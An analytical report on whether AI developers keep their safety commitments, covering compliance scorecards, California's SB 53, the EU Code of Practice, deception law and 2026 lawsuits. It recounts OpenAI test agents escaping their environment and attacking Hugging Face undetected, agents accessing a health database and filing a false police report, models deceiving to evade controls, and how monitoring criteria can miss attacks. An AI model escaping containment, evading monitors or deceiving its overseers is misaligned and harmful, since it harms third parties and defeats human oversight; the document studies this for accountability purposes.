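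A standards body could collect better evidence by counting events that happen more often than disasters, such as an agent's blocked attempts to exceed its permissions. It could also introduce a new duty to different developers at different times, in random order, and see whether the count fell first among those who started first. Developers would have to define and record the events in the same way, and an outsider would need to check the logs, since a company could otherwise lower its count by recording fewer events.

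## Outside assessments of whether AI companies keep their commitments

Several outside groups have scored AI companies on their safety commitments. To give a score, each group had to turn broad wording into criteria, so their work also tests whether anyone can apply such wording consistently. Some scores measure whether a company did what it promised, while others rate only the text of its safety framework.

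### Thirty questions about the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested compliance most directly. They split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage in the original document, and scored the 16 companies that had joined by the end of 2024. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three questions: whether the company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered every kind of risk the document listed.

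Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for every company, 480 answers each, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They gave the same answer 75.6% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Just over half of the final answers were "yes", so two people answering at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time, which puts the researchers about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which suggests that breaking a broad promise into small questions reduces its vagueness but does not eliminate it.

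The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, had the lowest, at 13.3%. Companies did best on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, with an average of 92.2%. Many earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models for the commitment to cover. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%.

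The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this undertaking as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Counting Palantir as 0% in the abstract and 100% in the results would produce this gap.

The broadest wording was the hardest to score. One undertaking covers "protecting children" and "empowering trust and safety teams", and the White House never said how much of either was enough. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step to protect children. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The test for trust and safety teams was stricter, and a company had to show that its team had adequate resources or real authority. At least ten companies met the criterion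 on children, but only Google and Inflection met the one on teams. Part of that difference probably comes from how strict the researchers made each criterion.

The researchers' 30 questions cover only the document's specific undertakings, not its umbrella duty to ensure that products are safe before release. The results also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but customers want that information anyway, so companies might have reported it without the commitment.

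These scores describe what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and later measurements use different criteria. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score how much companies disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the 2025 edition added new questions and new companies, including xAI, which scored 14, so the same companies did not necessarily become more secretive. The index also measures disclosure in general, on subjects such as training data and monitoring after release, so a company can lose points without breaking a promise.

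### Scoring the text of a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores the wording of twelve companies' frameworks. On each of 65 criteria, a framework could earn from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. A firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the four subject areas, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

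Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the combined best provisions was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, a practice that banks and manufacturers have long used.

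The scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, are the most relevant to umbrella duties. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an assessor cannot tell whether a company has exceeded the risk it promised to stay below.

A good score doesn't mean that a framework would work. A company could earn points for setting thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by people with too little expertise. The researchers also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't apply to the version that replaced it in February 2026.

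Scoring the text of companies' safety frameworks rather than their conduct can change how they rank. On text, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% against 20%) because its framework described threats and monitoring more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, a website that considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results can be right, since Meta may have written a more specific framework but done less safety work than Google DeepMind.

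### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies write, do and disclose. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the newest edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, such as risk assessment and governance, and the index averages their grades. The evidence covers 37 indicators, but each expert decided how much each one should count.

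Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a durable replacement.

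A panel can consider conduct that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but its grades are harder to check. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often two experts gave the same company the same grade. Wang and colleagues published their rate of agreement, even though it was unflattering.

The index also counts things that have little to do with keeping promises. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but declining to endorse it does not breach an earlier pledge. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so some of the fall may reflect missing information.

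Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this area, so the two assessments are not fully independent, and it is less surprising that both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top.

| Assessment | What it scored | Evidence up to | Who scored | Highest and lowest |
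|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Compliance with the 2023 White House commitments | December 2024 | Two researchers, then the whole team | OpenAI 83.3%, Apple 13.3% |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Text of twelve frameworks | 2025 | Two researchers, with two reviewers | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Text, conduct and disclosure together | 3 June 2026 | Seven outside experts | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |

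OpenAI could score 83.3% for compliance and 33% for its framework because the two scores measure different things. It had published evidence of 25 of the 30 steps the White House document mentioned, but it promised much less in its own framework than the researchers would expect from a high-risk industry.

### Two disputes under the Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. This deadline made some companies easy to assess. Six signatories had published nothing when SaferAI made its assessment. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no full public framework in the evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026.

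xAI's case was less clear because the framework it published in February 2025 was marked as a draft and applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months but did not publish the final framework until August. If a draft counts as a published safety framework, xAI met the Seoul deadline and missed only its own. Its critics held that the framework had to govern the models a company is selling, which would make xAI six months late. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

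The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4 in July. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in the draft, and the final version left those thresholds out. The company also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied to critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He may well be right, but testing alone would not meet the commitment to share results.

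The dispute over Google concerned the timing of a report. In March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled "experimental", and about three weeks later it published a short model card. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires companies to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it and calls for their approaches to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". Neither passage sets a date for publishing results or settles whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Google first said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. It later said it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments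 and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google's reading fits the wording of the commitment, but the critics have the better argument about its purpose, because calling a model experimental doesn't deter anyone who wants to misuse it. An adjudicator could have settled the question for every signatory with one published ruling, for example that any public release is a deployment and that test results are due the same day. Without an adjudicator, the next company to release an "experimental" model can repeat Google's argument.

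### Rating the arrangement instead of the companies

No outside body has the job of making such a ruling, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that even outside checks on compliance are limited. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on content provenance and worst on model weights. Wang and colleagues found the same best and worst areas, so the study cited is probably theirs and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

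In April 2026, Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compared AI companies' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements: sentencing software in American courts, the regulation of medical devices that use AI, the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspections and the UK's AI Security Institute. It rated each arrangement "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing" on the same six questions. Voluntary commitments failed on four: whether their authority is legitimate, whether anyone holds the companies accountable, whether the people affected can contest a decision, and whether the arrangement would survive a failure inside one company. The only other failing rating went to the UK institute, because it can't force a developer to change or withhold a model.

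Rost's test of accountability requires that somebody can observe a company's conduct, question the company about it, and impose consequences. He rated American medical device regulation "strong" because regulators review devices before sale, hold public advisory meetings and can order recalls. Rost gave all the ratings himself, and he accepted that voluntary commitments may have rated poorly because companies designed them weakly rather than because advanced AI is especially hard to oversee. The ratings don't measure any company's behaviour, since a developer keeping its promises gives outsiders no more power to act if it stops.

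### Three criteria for "robust internal controls"

The 2026 White House pledge requires "robust internal controls", and an assessor could try to score that phrase the way Wang and colleagues scored the earlier commitments. Suppose two assessors have access to a company's records and use these criteria:

1. A written policy gives a named officer outside the product teams the power to stop a training run or a release, and only a recorded vote of the board can overrule that officer.
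2. The assessors draw a random sample of 200 alerts from the past 90 days, and the records show that a person reviewed at least 190 of them within an hour.
3. In the past year, internal auditors had AI agents attempt 100 forbidden actions without warning the monitoring staff, and the monitoring system caught at least 95.

Two competent assessors should nearly always agree on these, because they would read the same policy and count the same records. But a company could pass all three and still have poor controls.

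The first criterion shows that the officer has the power to stop a release, but not that the officer would be willing to use it. An officer who has approved twenty launches in a row may have reviewed twenty safe models, or may expect to be fired for objecting. The criterion is still worth including because only Anthropic's framework described an executive risk officer in detail when SaferAI scored it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

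The second criterion covers only the alerts the system raised. A system that misses nearly everything raises few alerts, so staff can easily review them all within an hour. They can also close an alert without understanding it.

The third criterion tests detection directly and is fairly demanding. A system that catches 90% of such attempts has only about a 6% chance of catching at least 95 out of 100, while one that catches 98% has about a 98% chance. But the auditors choose the attempts, and they may choose ones they already know how to catch. A capable model might try something they had not imagined. One of the institute's reviewers also pointed out that "detection is not prevention", and a system that notices an intrusion an hour later would pass.

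Adding more criteria would help, but each would have similar gaps, and a company would learn to meet the list. The assessors would do better to score the three criteria and then judge separately, with written reasons, whether the controls are robust. If the company met all three criteria but exempted its most capable internal model from monitoring, the assessors could still conclude that its controls were not robust. They would probably disagree more often about this judgment than about the scores, so they should publish the two results separately.

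### What assessors need inside access to see

A company could show only the first of those criteria in a published policy. The others require logs, audit records and a sample that the company did not choose. Wang and colleagues had none of these, so they would have given zero to a company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it, and passed one that published a good security policy but ignored it. The Future of Life Institute likewise assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

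Public evidence is better for identifying some failures than for confirming that a company kept its commitments. It can show that a framework is missing, that a report came out late or that a company removed a threshold from its policy. But outsiders can't use it to tell whether a developer ran a dangerous model internally with its monitoring switched off, whether managers overruled a worried engineer, or whether a model nearly escaped its test environment.

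The audits and embedded evaluators that companies promised in September 2026 could supply some of the missing evidence. The three scoring exercises cannot show whether companies have kept those promises, because their most recent evidence predates the promises by three months. Failing to find a published audit would not settle the question either, since a company might have completed one without publishing it.

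When a company publishes an outside assessment, readers should check what the auditor could see, which criteria it used, who paid for it, and whether the company could remove anything from the report. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full account of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. An auditor could withhold those details and still publish its criteria, the result for each one, and a list of the records it requested but did not receive.

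## Complaints and lawsuits against AI developers

Unlike an outside assessor that gives a company a low score, a court can make the company change. In 2026, a watchdog group, several state attorneys general and four advocacy groups each accused AI developers of breaking the law on safety. Much of their evidence came from the companies' own statements. None of the cases appears to have reached a ruling on its merits.

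### Making a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. But the legislature let each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a developer can comply with the law by setting lenient thresholds and keeping to them.

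The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how a developer manages them, and whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless assurance could still be unlawful. A developer that honestly misread its framework might be able to defend its claim that it complied, but the law has no matching exception for the failure to comply.

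A violation of SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting certain dangers, but members of the public can't use SB 53 to claim damages from a developer that ignored its framework.

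A developer may also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, called the resulting duty a low floor. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, provided that it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

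California's law doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether it complies. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois has since passed a law that includes audits. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI backed the stronger Illinois and New York versions.

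### What signing the EU Code does

Until European harmonised standards exist, the EU's AI Act lets a developer rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate that it complies. Harmonised standards are technical standards that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators must assume it complies with the act unless they can show otherwise. Signing the code doesn't bring this presumption, though people often say it does, so it doesn't shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

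Developers that don't sign the code, such as Meta, have the same duties under the act and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. To fine a developer, the Commission would have to find a breach of the act, such as a failure to assess and reduce systemic risks, because breaking the code is not itself an offence. However, the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

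Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

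### When a safety claim is deceptive

Framework laws apply only to developers that meet their definitions, while deception law, which is older, covers almost any company's claims about its products. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

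Materiality could be difficult to show for claims about unreleased models. A hospital choosing an AI agent might care whether the developer can contain its experiments, but a student using a chatbot for homework might not. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5. A first violation usually leads to an order, and the company faces financial penalties if it later breaks that order. The commission would have to make the order more specific than the one LabMD defeated.

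California's Unfair Competition Law has three main branches, and a plaintiff needs to prove a violation of only one. The "unlawful" branch covers business practices that violate other laws, such as privacy statutes. The "unfair" branch covers some practices that no specific law forbids. Courts disagree about how to test for unfairness, but one test weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Under the "fraudulent" branch, the plaintiff must show that the public is likely to be deceived but, unlike in ordinary fraud, doesn't have to prove intent.

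The attorney general can seek civil penalties under this law, while private plaintiffs can get only an injunction or their money back. Since voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. They might try to enforce SB 53 indirectly through its "unlawful" branch. SB 53 reserves its own civil penalty for the attorney general, but a court could reasonably decide either way on whether this prevents others from seeking an injunction.

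Safety promises usually concern a company's conduct more than its product's features, but the California Supreme Court has allowed challenges to such claims too. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike over statements in its press releases and letters about working conditions at the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment strongly protects. The court disagreed, ruling four to three that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included potential customers, and wanted to protect its sales.

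In *Kasky v. Nike*, the California Supreme Court did not decide whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without ruling on the main issue, and the parties settled. The *Kasky* reasoning applies fairly well to an AI developer's claim that it monitors its test agents, but not to its opinion that society will be safer if everyone has access to AI, which nobody can check against company records. A safety framework written mainly for regulators would be harder to classify, though a developer that also advertises the framework to business customers would find it hard to argue that the document is only policy debate.

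### Puffery

A company can also defend a statement by calling it puffery. In 2003 a California appeals court treated a satellite television company's advertised promise of a "crystal clear" picture as puffery, but it let the plaintiffs continue with claims about the number of channels and the length of the programme guide, because a customer could count those. Similarly, in 2019 the Second Circuit rejected a suit by shareholders of the health insurer Cigna who had relied on general statements about compliance and integrity in its code of ethics.

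These invented statements show how the distinction might work for AI developers:

| Statement | What a plaintiff would need | Strength of a puffery defence |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Proof that the company's attitude was not serious | Strong |
| "We have robust monitoring" | Expert evidence on what counts as robust | Uncertain |
| "We test every model for cyberattack ability before release" | A release date and a missing test | Weak |
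| "Staff watch our test agents at all times" | Records showing an unattended hour | Weak |

If a developer released a model on Monday and first ran the cyberattack test on Thursday, the third statement was false, and the plaintiff doesn't have to show how much testing is enough. The developer could defend the first statement by pointing to its safety team, budget and published papers. Even if the developer had behaved recklessly, a court would have trouble identifying which fact made that statement false.

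A court could treat "robust" as either a factual claim or puffery. If a developer said its monitoring was robust but had none, the vagueness of the word wouldn't protect it. If its monitoring system missed a third of attacks, both sides would bring experts to argue over whether the system was robust. An umbrella duty written only in general terms is therefore a poor basis for a deception claim, but a specific rule under it can be a good one.

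### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 concerned a clause that OpenAI called ambiguous. In February 2026, the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The accompanying *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

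The Midas Project argued that the model's High rating in cybersecurity meant OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards protect against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release. The group therefore argued that OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 now forbids.

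OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. But Nolan reports that the company also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. Under that clarification, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's assessment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53.

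Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project said OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contrasts the system card's introduction, where OpenAI stated that it was activating the safeguards, with page 29, where the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

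Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depended on substitute tests for long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was developing better tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's confident conclusion harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the disputed ability. OpenAI's uncertainty about autonomy also led to less protection, even though the company had treated uncertainty about cyber capability as a reason to add protection.

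OpenAI's best argument is that it classified the model as High out of caution. If regulators punish a company over safeguards that follow from a precautionary rating, the next company may rate its model only "Medium". The critics' best argument is that OpenAI wrote the framework, so it should bear the risk of unclear drafting. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read ambiguous laws that impose penalties in favour of the accused. Nobody knows which approach a California court would take to a framework that a company wrote and a statute made binding.

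A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's explanation clarified the framework or changed it. If it only clarified the framework, OpenAI complied. If it introduced a new condition, OpenAI should have published a revised framework and its reasons for the change, and the company would still have to explain why the new condition applied to a model it was already releasing.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has not announced any finding or penalty since. The complaint's only visible result is that OpenAI had to explain publicly how it reads the clause. The clause therefore remains as unclear for the next model as it was before.

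### Two frameworks at one company

In September, the Midas Project further accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The dispute concerned a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May.

Under that framework, OpenAI assesses each new model in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It gives the model a risk level from one to three in each area, and the levels determine the safeguards. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project found no published levels for the June preview of GPT-5.6, its full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

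OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most severe risks. OpenAI said the newer document explained how those practices met regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so following it would leave one of the four promised assessments undone.

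If OpenAI did all four assessments privately, its failure to publish the levels might still be a breach, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if it never did the loss-of-control assessment. The attorney general could use a subpoena to find out whether it did, but no outcome has been announced.

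A developer with two frameworks can cite whichever it followed, and outsiders may not know which one SB 53 makes binding. The legislature could fix this by requiring each company to designate one framework and treat any other safety policy as additional to it. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for keeping two, since regulators want particular headings that its engineers may not find useful. The company still has to do what it promised under those headings.

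### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack to the company days later.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out. It also says the company assured people that it ran experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight.

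"Constant oversight" is the most useful of these assurances to California because any period without monitoring would contradict it. The state alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. "Secure" is less exact, but a test environment that agents can leave has failed at its main purpose. A group of attorneys general made the same point in August, writing that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" environment was secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

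These phrases come partly from the state's summary of OpenAI's statements, so the original wording will matter. If OpenAI said that it "aims to" monitor every test, it has a defence that an unconditional promise would not give it. The date of each statement also matters, because an assurance could have been true when OpenAI gave it but become false later.

The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Breaking an internal policy isn't automatically illegal, especially if the public never saw it. But it could show that the company knew what it should have done, as SeaWorld's internal rules did, and that its public assurances were misleading when it made them.

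Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

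In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable under nuisance law for promoting lead paint for the inside of homes when they knew it was harmful. That paint was already in homes where children lived, whereas most of the danger from OpenAI's tests lies in attacks that have not happened. OpenAI could also argue that a series of separate intrusions does not interfere with a right the public shares. The state's best answer is probably that the same faulty safeguards put everyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

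Bonta summarised his position as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). This is an umbrella duty that the law would impose whether or not OpenAI had promised anything.

California is seeking an injunction, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If California wins, the judge will have to specify these measures in enough detail for OpenAI to comply.

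The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these were company-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading communications as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

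OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Those steps could persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary, but neither they nor other companies' failures would rebut the claim about OpenAI's earlier assurances.

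The two sides also disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. The California Attorney General says the company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. The case remains at the allegations stage.

### Why SB 53 is not a separate claim

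The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on stopping nuisances, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and the other press accounts also describe only those two claims. The size of the penalty is consistent with this, since the state could have sought up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law, but it did not centre its case on that law.

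One likely reason is that SB 53 didn't cover the attack well. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Developers must report some incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack that exposes a company's data and injures nobody can easily meet neither definition.

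In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The request supports the view that the law has a gap, though Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

The gap may be narrower than OpenAI's request suggests. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that developers must already assess the risk that a model will escape oversight during internal use. If OpenAI's published framework promised particular controls for internal models and the company did not apply them, Bonta could allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, even though the attack itself was not reportable.

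He may also have preferred the older laws for their remedies. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but doesn't mention court orders to change a company's practices. The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law both allow injunctions, and lawyers and judges can draw on decades of decisions applying them. The lack of an SB 53 claim therefore suggests that a law written mainly for transparency may be less useful than older, general laws when an attorney general wants to stop dangerous testing. It doesn't show that OpenAI followed its framework.

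### A lawsuit based on the companies' warnings

Four days before California sued, the advocacy groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI brought a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* sets out the claim.

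California bases its deception claim on OpenAI's assurances that its testing was safe, while the groups also use executives' warnings that AI is dangerous. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility that AI will end the world, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who puts the chance that things will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

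The groups argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. As evidence that the danger is already here, they cite incidents attributed to the companies' agents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. They seek an injunction, not damages.

Private plaintiffs face at least two obstacles that California does not. One is that they must show they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission, as long as that work isn't just preparation for the lawsuit. A group that had to rewrite its safety training because of AI agents might qualify, but a general fear of catastrophe would not be enough.

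The other obstacle is the remedy. According to the complaint, "Defendants must be stopped", but a judge would have to specify what five companies with different models must stop doing. A court could feasibly order them to isolate test agents from the internet, while an order not to develop uncontrollable AI would require it to decide what control means and how much of it is enough. The case has no reported ruling.

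### Other states and the federal inquiry

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before California sued the company. The suit accused them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The attorney general called it the first state-led lawsuit against them. By November, at least eight states had cases pending over alleged harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

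British Columbia has also sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These cases concern a product in public use, so injured users can describe what happened to them. A claim about internal testing depends much more on company records.

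Alabama opened the inquiry closest to California's. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the July attack, issued under the state's deceptive trade practices law. A subpoena demands evidence and is not a finding of wrongdoing, and Alabama has announced no result.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack can't have been its original cause. The agency has not announced any charges. It could ask companies for the documents behind their safety claims. This would help even if the agency never went to court, because it could tell developers which claims it considers misleading.

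### OpenAI's agreement with California

Bonta already had a promise from OpenAI that was more binding than a voluntary framework. In 2025, he agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for commitments that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the agreement as binding.

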